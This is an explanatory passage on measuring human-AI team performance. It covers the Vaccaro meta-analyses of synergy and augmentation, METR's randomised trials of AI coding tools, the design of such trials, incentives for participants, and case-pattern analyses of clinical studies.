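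Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone used Hedges' g in the best-known summary of this research. They found 74 papers, published between January 2020 and June 2023, that tested people alone, AI alone and both together. The papers reported 106 experiments, many with several conditions or measures, which gave 370 effect sizes. The table gives the pooled values of g, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets.

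| Experiments | Effect sizes | Synergy | Augmentation |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 370 | −0.23 (−0.39 to −0.07) | 0.64 (0.53 to 0.74) |
| Decision tasks | 336 | −0.27 (−0.44 to −0.10) | 0.65 (0.54 to 0.76) |
| Creation tasks | 34 | 0.19 (−0.09 to 0.48) | 0.52 (0.11 to 0.93) |
| AI stronger alone | 249 | −0.54 (−0.71 to −0.37) | 0.74 (0.63 to 0.85) |
| Person stronger alone | 121 | 0.46 (0.28 to 0.66) | 0.40 (0.25 to 0.54) |

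On average, people did better with AI than without it, but the team did worse than its better member. Where the AI was stronger, people gained the most from its help and the team also fell furthest short of the AI. The two figures in the last row should be equal, because the person is the baseline for both. They differ only because of how the statistical model pools the data, and Vaccaro and colleagues got 0.39 for both when they fitted separate models.

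Vaccaro and colleagues describe an experiment by Cabrera and colleagues that shows the same pattern with the interface, participant pool and AI accuracy held constant. People spotted fake hotel reviews with 55% accuracy alone and 69% with the AI, and identified birds with 81% accuracy alone and 90% with the AI. The AI alone scored 73% on both tasks. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI. This is plausible, but another possible reason is that a person made the final decision in over 95% of the systems, and someone weaker than the AI who overrules it without special insight will pull the result down towards their own level.

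The difference between decision and creation tasks is statistically significant. The positive figure for creation tasks is based on 34 effect sizes and is not significant, since its interval includes zero. MIT Sloan's press release *Humans and AI* (2024) therefore overstated the result when it described these collaborations as "often better than the best of humans or AI working independently" for many creative tasks.

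Results also varied widely around the averages. About 98% of the variation in the synergy results came from something other than sampling error, so −0.23 is a poor prediction for any particular team. The augmentation figure may be too high, because smaller experiments reported larger gains, which would happen if journals preferred positive results. Vaccaro and colleagues found no such pattern in the synergy results.

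All of this research predates current models. Many experiments used image classifiers or simple statistical models, and 65 of the 370 effect sizes came from experiments in which researchers simulated the AI. Synergy rose with the year of publication, from −0.56 in 2020 to 0.11 in 2023, but the 2023 figure isn't distinguishable from zero.

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) provide a newer summary for generative AI in *AutoAnalysis*, using AI agents to find the papers, read them and extract the numbers. By 26 October 2026 the agents had collected 1,955 effect sizes from 420 papers, with almost no overlap with the earlier set. Augmentation was 0.53 (0.45 to 0.61) and synergy was −0.35 (−0.52 to −0.18), or −0.20 without eight outlying experiments. The earlier pattern therefore also holds for generative AI, at least in published experiments. Individual experiments can show the opposite. In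 *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy* (2026), people who worked with the language model GPT-4o did better than GPT-4o alone.

The synergy figure is based on much less data than the augmentation figure. Only 54 of the 451 experiments tested the AI alone, and they supplied 171 of the 1,955 effect sizes. The other experiments can show that people benefit from AI, but not whether the people were needed. Vaccaro and colleagues also checked only small samples of the agents' work, and they accepted only peer-reviewed papers, so most of the models are probably well behind the best ones now available. Teams in which the person and the AI handled different parts of the task showed more synergy, but these teams may have differed from the others in many ways, so the finding should be tested in a proper experiment.

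### Whether people had a chance to learn

Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, argue that the 2024 result looks bad partly because of how researchers designed the experiments. They re-examined the same 74 papers. In the typical study, participants had one session of about 30 cases, with no practice, and never learned whether their answers were right. Only 10 of the papers included outcome feedback (showing people the correct answer after each case). Without it, people have little chance to learn when the AI is reliable.

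The reanalysis compared synergy with and without feedback, then repeated the comparison for the experiments in which the AI explained its output. The intervals are Bayesian credible intervals, which serve the same purpose here as confidence intervals.

| Conditions | Effect sizes | Synergy (g) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| No feedback | 272 | −0.17 | −0.37 to 0.00 |
| Feedback | 98 | 0.12 | −0.28 to 0.34 |
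| Explanations without feedback | 148 | −0.31 | −0.48 to −0.11 |
| Explanations with feedback | 24 | 0.30 | −0.18 to 0.48 |

Explanations without feedback were associated with clearly negative synergy. The intervals for the other three combinations of explanations and feedback include or touch zero. The estimated benefit of feedback is 0.34 overall (−0.01 to 0.69) and 0.60 among experiments with explanations (0 to 0.94). It makes sense that feedback would help when the AI gives explanations, because an explanation can persuade people whether or not the AI is right, and feedback lets them find out which explanations to believe.

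But none of the papers tested the same task with and without feedback, so the result is correlational. Researchers who gave feedback may also have chosen different tasks or participants. Berger and colleagues repeated the analysis while accounting for other recorded features of the experiments, one at a time, and the direction of the result stayed the same in all 12 versions. This is somewhat reassuring, but it can't account for differences that nobody recorded. The most encouraging figure also rests on only 24 effect sizes. The press release from the Max Planck Institute for Human Development, *Human learning is an underestimated factor in the success of human–AI teams*, suggests the earlier verdict was "overly pessimistic". That may be true, and an experiment that randomly assigned feedback could settle the question fairly cheaply.

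An evaluator who gives the team feedback should also give it to the people working alone, or T − H will mix the benefit of the AI with the benefit of learning from the feedback. The feedback should resemble what people would get at work, including how long it takes to arrive. A shop manager soon finds out about ordering too many coats, but a radiologist may wait two years to learn about a missed cancer.

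### When the AI is far ahead

As A rises, synergy becomes harder to achieve even if people get no worse at working with the AI. Suppose a person corrects half of the AI's errors and wrongly overrules 5% of its right answers. With an AI that gets 800 of 1,000 cases right, the person corrects 100 errors and overrules 40 right answers, so the team gets 860. With an AI that gets 980 right, the person corrects 10 errors and overrules 49 right answers, so the team gets 941. Synergy falls from 6 points to −3.9. If the person scores 70% alone, augmentation rises from 16 points to 24.1.

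If the person corrects a share c of the AI's errors and spoils a share s of its right answers, the team beats the AI only while the AI's accuracy, A, is below c / (c + s). In this example, that threshold is 0.5 / 0.55, or about 91%. To help the AI that is 98% accurate, this person could spoil no more than about 1% of its right answers.

*A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) derives a related limit for people who misuse the AI's advice to some degree. When the person and the AI share much of their information, synergy is possible only while the AI is strong enough to help but not strong enough to replace the person. This window narrows as their information overlaps more. *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty* (2026) concludes that accuracy alone doesn't guarantee synergy, which also depends heavily on whether the person and the AI make the same mistakes. On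 real forecasting questions, current models didn't meet the conditions for synergy, and prompts designed to make their errors differ from people's had little effect.

A team can have little room to improve on the AI alone even when the AI is far from perfect. Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, combined human and AI answers and reached 69.3%, against 68.9% for the AI alone. The AI was wrong and the person right on only 8.9% of the items. The AI's confidence was little help in finding those items, because it was similar for right and wrong answers.

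When the AI is far better than people at the task, a negative synergy is unsurprising and doesn't mean that the people performed badly. If the organisation may use the AI alone, the result is still a good reason to do so. If it must involve people, the useful figures are T − H, which is what people gain from the AI, and A − T, which is the performance lost by involving them. The evaluator can look for a protocol that reduces this loss, such as asking people to overrule the AI only when they have information it lacks.

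### Synergy as evidence of a reliable process

Many researchers treat synergy as a yes-or-no property that a team has if T is above max(H, A). Ferrario, Facchini and Durán (2026), in *Epistemology Gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions*, object that this leaves out how large the gain is and what it takes to achieve it. Nobody can establish synergy until the correct answers are known, so a doctor can't use it to decide whether to follow the AI on today's patient. Synergy is also purely relative, so a team that scores 50 has it if its members score 40 and 45, even if 50 is too low to be useful.

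Some of these faults are easy to fix. An evaluator can report the size of T − max(H, A) instead of a yes or no, and report T beside it so that readers notice a bad team. The after-the-fact problem, which all measures of accuracy share, is harder to fix. It leaves open what a team's past results justify believing about its next answer.

Ferrario and colleagues take their answer from reliabilism, the philosophical view that a belief is justified if it comes from a process that usually gets things right. They treat the person and the AI, working under a fixed protocol, as such a process. A patient is justified in accepting the team's diagnosis if the process is reliable, and a record of synergy is one piece of evidence of reliability. Other evidence includes tests on the right kinds of cases, trained users, and monitoring after deployment. Synergy is neither necessary nor sufficient for reliability.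 A person who always defers to a perfect AI is part of a reliable process, but the team can't have synergy because it can't beat the AI.

This seems the right status for synergy, although the proposal gives no method for weighing one kind of evidence against another. As Ferrario and colleagues recognise, the record applies only to a particular protocol and version of the AI. When a supplier replaces the model, the evaluator needs at least a small new test.

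To take account of cost, they propose a net gain:

net gain = (T − max(H, A)) − λc

Here c is the cost of the collaboration and λ is the smallest gain the institution demands for each unit of cost. Suppose working together adds 2 minutes per case, and a hospital wants at least 1 point of accuracy for each extra minute. A synergy of 6 points leaves a net gain of 4, while a synergy of half a point leaves a net loss of 1.5. Ferrario and colleagues imagine a forensic laboratory in which an examiner and a voice-comparison tool nearly always agree. Working together makes them slightly more accurate, but each extra step takes the examiner's time and must be defensible in court, and cases are piling up. The laboratory welcomes synergy when c is low but doesn't otherwise pursue it.

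They also advise regulators not to make synergy a legal requirement, because organisations would then work towards a narrow relative measure and neglect the rest of the process. In the earlier example, such a requirement would also force a hospital to choose the worse team. The person and the 80% AI had a synergy of 6 points and got 86.0% of cases right, whereas the same person and the 98% AI had negative synergy but got 94.1% right.

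## Designing a trial with real people

Augmentation, T − H, compares people's work with the AI to the work they would have done without it, which nobody can observe directly. A randomised trial estimates augmentation by randomly assigning which people work with the AI, or which tasks they use it on, so the arms (the conditions being compared) should differ systematically only in access to the AI. The result can still mislead if the evaluator picks unusual tasks or pays people for the wrong thing, or if people who dislike their arm drop out. METR had several of these problems in two trials of AI coding tools.

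### METR's 2025 trial

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) describes the first trial, which paid 16 developers $150 an hour. They had worked on their large open-source projects for five years on average. The developers listed real tasks, such as bugs to fix, and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin flip then determined whether they could use AI on each task. They completed 246 tasks, 136 of them with AI allowed, which took about two hours each. When they could use AI, they mostly used Cursor Pro, a code editor with built-in AI, and the models Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet.

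Tasks took 19% longer when developers could use AI, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39%. The developers had forecast that AI would cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they still believed it had cut it by 20%. Outside experts were further off, with economists predicting a 39% cut and machine learning specialists 38%. The developers were reasonably good at predicting which tasks would take longest (forecast and actual times correlated at about 0.6), so they mainly misjudged the effect of AI. Screen recordings showed that with AI they spent less of their time writing code and looking things up, and more writing prompts, waiting and checking the AI's output. They accepted fewer than 44% of its suggestions.

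The 19% figure applies to early-2025 tools used by experts who knew their code very well. Coding tools have improved a great deal since then, so the figure is not a valid estimate for current ones.

### Choosing the people and the tasks

A trial's result applies to people and tasks like the ones in it. In an earlier experiment by Peng and colleagues, AI cut programmers' time by 56%, but the task was to build a very basic web server. Becker and colleagues point out that most programming is unlike that, and that the AI had probably seen many similar programs in training. When a sample is unrepresentative, the effect often varies with some feature of the people or tasks. AI slowed METR's developers more on tasks they knew better, so it might well have sped up newcomers to the same code.

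The AI also changes which tasks people choose to do. METR (2026) imagines an engineer who spends half of an eight-hour day writing documents and half writing code changes, each of which takes an hour. AI then halves the time for a code change. The original four documents and four code changes now take six hours instead of eight, a gain of 33%. If the engineer still splits the day evenly, they finish four documents and eight code changes, which would have taken 12 hours without AI, a gain of 50%. The gain in value lies somewhere between, provided the engineer divides the day sensibly. If AI makes code changes five times faster, the same method gives a range from 67% to 200%. A trial will therefore tend to understate the benefit if it uses tasks from before AI, and to overstate it if it uses tasks that people chose because they had AI.

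The evaluator should define the tasks before assignment. Otherwise people with AI might split their work into smaller pieces and seem to finish more of it. Counting output can also mislead. In the 2025 trial, developers with AI wrote 47% more lines of code per hour of forecast work, so an evaluator who scored lines of code would have reported a gain.

### Assigning people or tasks at random

METR assigned individual tasks to each arm, so every developer worked in both arms and differences in skill largely cancelled out. With few participants, this gives a more precise answer than assigning each person to one arm.

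The drawback is that people's experience in one arm can affect their work in the other. Raji and Liu (2025), in *Evaluating Prediction-Based Interventions with Human Decision Makers in Mind*, show that the way people respond to a predictive tool makes their decisions on different cases depend on one another, which breaks the usual assumptions for estimating the tool's effect. For example, a doctor who sees many AI alarms in the morning may be more suspicious of the unaided cases in the afternoon, so the AI affects the unaided arm too. An evaluator can test for this by varying how many AI cases each person gets and checking whether their unaided work changes. MASAI was open to the same problem because the same radiologists read scans for both groups.

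People also don't always follow the assigned condition. In METR's labelled recordings, developers didn't use AI on 16% of the tasks that allowed it, and 3 of 54 recordings showed cheating. The safest analysis keeps every task in the arm to which it was randomly assigned, because people don't choose at random which tasks to use AI on. This analysis estimates the effect of allowing AI, which is usually what an employer controls.

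### Using the same people twice

When the same people work both with and without the AI, having half of them start with it can remove the practice effect that may have inflated the AI's measured benefit in the fracture study. Suppose people score 70 at first, the AI adds 3 points, and practice adds 4 in the second round. If everyone starts unaided, they score 70 and then 77, so the AI seems to add 7 points. If half of them start with the AI instead, that half scores 73 with it and then 74 without it, so the AI seems to lower their scores by 1. The average of 7 and −1 is 3, the true effect. The large gap between 7 and −1 shows that practice affected the scores.

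Alternating the order of aided and unaided rounds doesn't help if people retain what they learn from the AI, because their later unaided work will be too good to be a fair baseline. Comparing only the first rounds avoids this but discards half of the data. People may also remember particular cases, so the evaluator needs either a long gap between rounds or a second set of equally hard cases.

### Answering before seeing the AI

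If people answer each case before they see the AI's answer, the evaluator learns exactly which answers the AI changed. But answering first may make people think harder or defend what they said, and it may not match real work, where the AI's suggestion may be on the screen from the start. People who know they will get help may also put little effort into the first answer, which lowers H and inflates augmentation.

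Two extra arms can detect whether asking participants for a first answer changes how they work. One group never sees the AI, and its scores should match those of the other participants' first answers. Another group sees the AI's answer immediately, and its scores should match those of the other participants' final answers. A clear difference in either comparison means that asking for a first answer had an effect.

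### Practice and feedback

A trial of beginners mostly measures how people cope with an unfamiliar tool. The evaluator should plot results by task number, because scores with the AI that are still rising when the trial ends are a sign of this problem. METR trained its developers in Cursor because only 44% had used it before. Becker and colleagues saw no clear improvement over the first 30 to 50 hours of use, so inexperience with the editor probably doesn't explain the slowdown.

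Feedback may matter more, since experiments that provided it showed higher synergy in Berger and colleagues' re-analysis. But seeing the correct answer to one case teaches people little about when to trust an AI, so participants need many cases. The AI's accuracy on those cases must also match what the researchers told participants. If researchers say the AI is 80% accurate but then choose hard cases on which it is right half the time, participants who stop trusting it are responding reasonably to what they saw.

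### Whether participants could have known the best answer

Researchers often conclude that participants relied on an AI too much or too little. *Decision Theoretic Foundations for Experiments Evaluating Human Decisions* (Hullman, Kale and Hartline, 2024) argues that many such conclusions don't follow, because even an ideal participant couldn't have worked out the best decision from the information given. In the paper's hypothetical study, people use an AI's delay predictions to decide whether to book flights. They know that the AI is 80% accurate, but not how often flights run late, and the researchers describe its confidence score too vaguely to make up for this. People who also see explanations follow more of the AI's wrong predictions, and the researchers conclude that the explanations cause over-reliance.

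To use the AI's warnings well, people need to know how often flights run late. Suppose the AI flags 80% of late flights and wrongly flags 20% of punctual ones. If half of all flights run late, a flagged flight has an 80% chance of being late. If only 10% do, then 100 flights produce 8 correct flags and 18 false ones, so the chance is 8 / 26, or 31%. If booking a late flight is as bad as avoiding a punctual one, people should avoid a flagged flight in the first case and book it in the second.

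The best decision also depends on the scoring rule. In an example from Hullman and colleagues, booking earns 0.5 if the flight is punctual and loses 1 if it is late, while declining loses 0.5 if it is punctual and earns 0.8 if it is late. If q is the chance of a delay, the two choices are equally good when 0.5 − 1.5q = −0.5 + 1.3q, so q is about 36%. A participant should therefore decline a flight with a 40% chance of delay, even though it will probably be on time.

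Hullman and colleagues reviewed 46 experiments on AI-assisted decisions from 2018 to 2021. Their argument applied to 39 of them, all of which drew conclusions about flaws in people's decisions. Only 10 of the 39 gave participants enough information in at least one condition, and only seven consistently used the same rule to pay participants and to judge them.

None of this undermines T − H, because if chance decided who got the AI and those people did better, the AI caused the improvement. But it could undermine claims about bias. Professionals' knowledge of how common a disease is makes the problem worse when a test set contains extra cases. A radiologist who dismisses an alarm because the disease is rare in practice may be reasoning well. One would want to know how many true cases the intussusception readers expected before blaming them for the alarms they overruled.

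Researchers can fairly easily tell participants the possible outcomes, how often each occurs and how their answers will be scored, or show them enough solved examples to learn from. Hullman and colleagues also recommend simulating an ideal participant with and without the AI's advice before recruiting anyone. If the ideal participant barely gains from the advice, the trial is unlikely to detect whether real people use it well.

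### Paying participants

Even participants who know the best answer may have little reason to look for it. Holstein, Hemmer and colleagues (2026), in *When Thinking Pays Off*, show that ordinary payment can make over-reliance a sensible choice. In their model, people accept the AI's answer when:

P(AI) ≥ P(H) − λ / (γ + β)

P(AI) and P(H) are the chances that the AI and the person are right, λ is the cost of the person's effort, γ is the reward for a correct answer and β is the penalty for a wrong one. Suppose a correct answer earns 6 pence, a wrong one has no penalty, and the effort of thinking costs the person the equivalent of 1 penny. Someone who would be right 80% of the time is then better off accepting the AI's answer if the AI is right more than about 63% of the time.

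In a trial of whether different payment would help, 180 people had five minutes to identify up to 30 distorted photographs. They saw the AI's answer and its confidence, then either accepted the answer or chose one themselves. Each payment scheme had 60 participants and the same maximum payout. One scheme paid a bonus for every correct answer that people chose themselves, while the dynamic bonus rewarded those answers only when the AI's confidence was low.

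| | Standard pay | Fixed bonus | Dynamic bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay for a correct answer | 6p | 3p | 3p |
| Bonus for choosing it oneself | None | 3p | 6p on some images |
| AI's answer accepted | 50.5% | 13.0% | 19.9% |
| Accuracy | 64.3% | 63.2% | 65.3% |
| Accuracy where people beat the AI | 49.9% | 48.2% | 57.3% |
| Images completed | 25.4 | 26.9 | 23.6 |

Both bonuses greatly reduced reliance. Under the dynamic scheme, people accepted the AI's answer on 10.1% of the images that carried a bonus and 45.2% of the others. On images where the AI was the better judge, they under-relied on it, accepting its answer 52.3% of the time, against 73.4% under standard pay. Some people gamed the scheme by choosing to answer themselves and then entering the AI's answer. With the fixed bonus, 45.4% of responses fitted this pattern, against 17.3% with standard pay. Honest agreement looks the same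 in the data, but several participants said they copied the AI's answer for the money.

The evidence that the dynamic bonus improved accuracy is much weaker than Holstein and colleagues suggest. They report the 1-point gain as highly significant, with a standardised effect of 0.09 and a t-statistic (the difference divided by its standard error) of 5.04. But with two groups of 60, an effect of 0.09 should give a t of about 0.09 × √(60 / 2), or 0.5. A t of 5.04 would take roughly 6,000 people per group, so they probably counted statistical weights as people. The same correction gives a t of about 1.4 for the larger gain on images where people beat the AI, below the usual significance threshold of about 2. The corrected t for the fall in reliance is about 7, still well above the threshold.

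The dynamic group also worked more slowly. Multiplying accuracy by the number of images completed gives about 15.4 correct answers per person, compared with 16.3 under standard pay. An employer who cares about correct answers per hour might therefore prefer standard pay. Evaluators should pay participants for the outcome they intend to score, including speed if speed matters, and keep the incentives close to those of the real job.

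### How many people and how many tasks

For a simple comparison of two groups, a trial needs about 16 / d² people per arm to have an 80% chance of detecting a standardised effect of d. Detecting an effect of 0.5 takes 64 people per arm, and detecting one of 0.09 takes nearly 2,000. If a trial is too small, its confidence interval is usually wide enough to include both a benefit and a harm from the AI. If the result is statistically significant anyway, the estimate probably overstates the size of the effect.

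Adding people can't make up for a shortage of tasks. The tasks in a trial are a sample from all the tasks that the team might face, just as the participants are a sample of people, and the AI may help on some tasks and hurt on others. If everyone does every task, and leaving aside other noise, the standard error of the average effect is:

√(σₚ² / nₚ + σₜ² / nₜ)

Here σₚ and σₜ are the standard deviations of the AI's effect across people and across tasks, and nₚ and nₜ are the numbers of people and tasks. Suppose 200 people each do the same 10 tasks, with σₚ = 10 points and σₜ = 15. An analysis that ignores the variation between tasks gives a standard error of 0.7, so an average gain of 5 points has a 95% interval of about 3.6 to 6.4. Including that variation raises the standard error to 4.8 and widens the interval to about −4.4 to 14.4.

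The narrow interval is fair evidence of whether other people would gain on these 10 tasks, but it is very little evidence of whether people would gain on other tasks, which is how readers usually interpret the result. Doubling the number of people would barely change the standard error of 4.8, while doubling the number of tasks would cut it to 3.4. One quick check is to leave out one task at a time and see whether the result changes much. Researchers who re-analysed one reported synergy found that it did not generalise across items. METR's 2025 trial had the opposite weakness, with plenty of tasks but only 16 people.

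### Fixing the analysis in advance

The raw times in METR's 2025 trial show a 34% slowdown with AI. By chance, the AI arm got slightly harder tasks, and Becker and colleagues used the developers' forecasts to correct for this, which gave the published figure of 19%. The correction is sound because the developers made their forecasts before the tasks were randomly assigned. But someone who had seen both figures could have picked the more convenient one, so the plan that names the primary outcome should also specify the formula for calculating it, which tasks to exclude, how to treat unfinished ones and which subgroups to examine.

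Researchers may be especially tempted to adjust subgroups after seeing the results. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026) re-examines METR's later data to see whether AI helped more on tasks where developers expected large savings. The first method gave odd results, so TFD tried different cut-offs and settled on one that gave a bigger contrast, a 12% speedup against 5%. TFD discloses this, so readers can discount a contrast that would otherwise look like a firm finding.

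### METR's follow-up

METR began the later trial in August 2025 with newer tools and 57 developers, 10 of them from the original group. The developers submitted more than 800 tasks from 143 code repositories, and a random draw again decided whether they could use AI on each. In February, METR (2026) estimated that AI cut the time per task by 18% for the returning developers, with an interval from a 38% cut to a 9% increase. For the new recruits, the estimate was a 4% cut, with an interval from a 15% cut to a 9% increase. TFD put the overall speedup at 6%.

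METR considers these figures unreliable, mainly because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to take part. Among those who took part, 30% to 50% said they had held back tasks that they didn't want to do unaided. One avoided tasks that would take 20 hours without AI but that AI could finish in two. METR had also cut the pay to $50 an hour, which probably made refusals more common.

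Randomisation can't correct for tasks that developers hold back, because it balances only the tasks they submit. Suppose AI saves 5% of the time on 60 tasks and 50% on another 40 of the same length. The true average saving is 23%. If developers hold back 30 of the 40 tasks where AI helps most, a perfectly randomised trial of the remaining 70 will show a saving of about 11%.

Problems also arose after assignment. Some developers were less likely to finish tasks randomly assigned to the arm without AI, and one finished none of them. An evaluator can detect this by comparing completion rates between arms, but can find out about tasks that developers held back from the trial only by asking. Other developers ran AI agents in the background while they worked on something else, so they couldn't say how long a task had taken.

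METR concludes that AI probably sped developers up by more than the estimates show. The direction is very likely right, but the data don't show how much larger the speedup was. As a rough exercise, TFD assumed that half of the tasks and developers were missing and that AI helped these about as much as it did in the best cases in the data. This gave a speedup of about 20%.

METR has since turned to other methods. In a survey of 349 technical workers, METR (2026) found that the median respondent thought AI had made their work 3 times as fast and 1.4 to 2 times as valuable, depending on the wording of the value question. Surveys are cheap, but developers in the 2025 trial misjudged AI's effect by about 40 percentage points, so these answers are weak evidence of the true gain. In July, METR researcher Thomas Kwa wrote that developers' preference for AI had ruled out a randomised trial (Kwa, 2026).

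### When nobody will work without AI

Higher pay and shorter trials may persuade some people to work without AI, and METR is considering both. Persuading them will be expensive, though, since the median respondent in METR's survey said they would give up 29% of their salary to keep their AI tools for a month. Assigning each person to a single arm would stop people from holding back particular tasks, but even more of them might refuse to join.

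Another option is to give everyone an AI and compare different systems. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot in which participants had eight hours to speed up a program that fine-tunes an AI model. They were randomly assigned either Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, a speedup of 1.8 times. Because METR set the task, participants couldn't keep it out of the study. But the result covers only one task, and it doesn't show how either group compares with people working without AI. If the older model had slowed people down, some of the measured speedup would only offset that slowdown.

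An evaluator can also vary the level of access, such as by giving some people full AI agents and others only code completion, or by setting random limits on daily use. People with a low limit will use the AI where it helps most, so the first hour of access may help far more than the tenth. An evaluator who compares five hours with ten therefore learns little about the benefit of having any access at all. People in the restricted group may also use their own AI accounts, which would shrink the measured difference.

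Researchers can also compare organisations that introduce AI at different times. Suppose one firm adopts a tool in March and its output rises from 100 to 130 by August, while output at a similar firm that hasn't yet adopted it rises from 100 to 110. The estimated effect is 30 − 10 = 20. Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, applied this method to AI coding tools at 718 firms. They found that coding productivity rose but that the gains did not fully carry through to software output. Code review became the bottleneck when firms used AI agents.

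The weakness is that firms choose when to adopt. A firm that was already about to grow may adopt early, and its growth may then look like an effect of the AI. Similar trends before adoption are reassuring, but they can't rule this out. A company that introduces a tool team by team can do better by randomizing the order. It has to randomize before the last team gets the tool, because after that no team without the tool is left for comparison.

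## Counting who corrected whom

A trial can show that a team scored 3 points below the AI alone without showing why. The people may have rejected good advice, or they may have given up right answers for bad advice, and the two problems have different remedies. Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi (2026), in *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?*, separate these causes by recording, for each case, whether the person's first answer, the AI's answer and the final answer were right (1) or wrong (0), in that order. The table shows how often each of the eight possible patterns occurred in two of the medical studies they re-analysed.

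| Pattern | What happened | Knee MRI | Colorectal endoscopy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 000 | Both were wrong, and so was the final answer | 82 | 1,126 |
| 001 | Both were wrong, but the person ended up right | 1 | 245 |
| 010 | The person rejected right advice | 238 | 251 |
| 011 | The AI corrected the person | 46 | 827 |
| 100 | The AI misled the person | 21 | 540 |
| 101 | The person rejected wrong advice | 202 | 954 |
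| 110 | Both were right, but the person ended up wrong | 11 | 173 |
| 111 | Both were right, and so was the final answer | 947 | 6,464 |
| Total | | 1,548 | 10,580 |

The final answer is right in 001, 011, 101 and 111, and the AI is right in 010, 011, 110 and 111. Subtracting the second group from the first cancels 011 and 111. Doing the same with the person's first answers gives a matching formula:

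- team − AI = 001 + 101 − 010 − 110
- team − person = 001 + 011 − 100 − 110

Dividing these counts by the number of decisions gives differences in accuracy. Synergy requires both differences to be positive. Cases where everyone was right or everyone was wrong appear in neither formula. Adding easy cases to a test therefore can't create or remove synergy, but it does make synergy look smaller.

### The correction conditions

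Suppose the person never abandons an answer that the AI shares. Then 001 and 110 are zero, and the two differences shrink to 101 − 010 and 011 − 100. Campagner and colleagues name a condition after each:

- *Human Correction* means that 101 exceeds 010. When the person overrules the AI, the person is usually right.
- *Algorithmic Correction* means that 011 exceeds 100. When the person gives way to the AI, the AI is usually right.

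Their main theorem is that a team which keeps its shared answers has synergy exactly when both conditions hold. If one member is stronger, one condition is enough. When the AI is stronger, for instance, Human Correction makes the team outperform the AI and therefore the person.

In practice, people sometimes abandon an answer they share with the AI. The two conditions still guarantee synergy if 001 is at least as large as 110. If 110 is larger, synergy requires 101 − 010 and 011 − 100 to each exceed 110 − 001. This last theorem follows from rearranging the two formulas.

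All of this is arithmetic, so no experiment could refute it, although the paper presents one of its case studies as empirical validation. The data can show which pattern held a team back.

### Two studies worked through

In the knee MRI study, 12 radiologists looked for lesions, gave a first answer, saw the AI's diagnosis and gave a final answer. The AI was simulated, with its accuracy set at 80%. Going by the table, the radiologists' first answers were right 76.3% of the time, the AI's diagnoses 80.2% and the final answers 77.3%.

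- team − AI = 1 + 202 − 238 − 11 = −46, or −3.0 points
- team − person = 1 + 46 − 21 − 11 = 15, or 1.0 point

So there was augmentation but no synergy. When the radiologists began with a wrong answer and received right advice, they took the advice in only 46 of 284 cases (16%), and did not take it in the other 238. When they were right and the AI was wrong, they kept their answer in 202 of 223 cases (91%). Human Correction failed because 202 is less than 238. *Under what influence* (Campagner, Fregosi and colleagues, 2026) gives the usual names for these two rates, relative AI reliance and relative self-reliance, and criticises the common practice of counting how often the final answer matches the AI's. That figure was 71% here, but it overstates reliance because the first answers already matched in 67% of cases.

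Trusting the AI more would not have produced synergy. If the radiologists had adopted the AI's answer in every disagreement where they kept their own, they would have gained 238 right answers and lost 202, and the team would still have had 10 fewer right answers than the AI alone. They needed to accept more of the right advice without accepting much more of the wrong advice.

These counts are better as an illustration than as evidence about radiologists, because they don't match the original report, *Rams, Hounds and White Boxes* (Cabitza, Campagner and colleagues, 2023). Twelve radiologists reading 120 scans make 1,440 decisions, not 1,548. The original accuracies also average about 81%, not 77%, which would put the team slightly above the AI. The reason for the mismatch is unclear. The original report also separates two versions of the AI's advice. The radiologists reached 84% to 85% accuracy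 with a plain diagnosis, and 73% to 80%, depending on expertise, with a heat map showing which parts of the image had most affected the AI's output. Each radiologist saw the two versions on different scans, and the comparison wasn't statistically significant, but pooling the versions may hide one that worked.

The colorectal study, *Experimental evidence of effective human–AI collaboration in medical decision-making* (2022), used a real AI device. Reverberi, Rigon and colleagues asked 21 endoscopists to judge from 504 short videos whether a growth in the bowel was an adenoma, and checked the answers against laboratory analysis of the tissue. The endoscopists were right 76.9% of the time alone and 80.2% with the AI, and the AI alone was right 72.9% of the time.

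- team − AI = 245 + 954 − 251 − 173 = 775, or 7.3 points
- team − person = 245 + 827 − 540 − 173 = 359, or 3.4 points

Both correction conditions hold by a wide margin. The endoscopists seem to have met them by judging how confident the AI was. The device gave no confidence score, but its label could change or disappear as the video played, and they took a steady label as a sign of confidence. They switched to the AI's answer in 89% of disagreements when it seemed very confident and in 28% when it seemed very unsure. Their impressions were informative, because the AI was right 91% of the time in the first case and 67% in the second.

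The size of the synergy depends on how one treats unclear answers. On average, the endoscopists couldn't make out a definite AI diagnosis for about 71 of the 504 videos, and the AI's accuracy of 72.9% counts all of these as errors. If a coin toss settled every unclear answer, whether from the AI or an endoscopist, the AI would score about 80.0%, the endoscopists alone 77.7% and the team 81.2%. The AI would then be the stronger member, and the synergy would fall from 3.4 points to about 1.2.

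The first answers in this study also came from a separate session at least two weeks earlier, so some of the changes probably come from ordinary inconsistency between two viewings. That would help explain why 001 and 110 are so much more common here than in the MRI study.

### The seven clinical studies

The other five studies covered heart tracings (ECGs), spinal X-rays and three kinds of endoscopy video. The table gives synergy in percentage points.

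| Study | Person | AI | Team | Rejected wrong advice (101) | Rejected right advice (010) | Synergy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knee MRI | 76.3% | 80.2% | 77.3% | 202 | 238 | −3.0 |
| ECG | 59.3% | 70.0% | 66.4% | 71 | 102 | −3.6 |
| Endoscopy, bleeding | 73.0% | 83.5% | 77.9% | 410 | 649 | −5.6 |
| Endoscopy, inflammation | 77.7% | 80.8% | 80.3% | 336 | 350 | −0.5 |
| Endoscopy, colitis | 82.6% | 80.0% | 84.2% | 494 | 345 | 1.6 |
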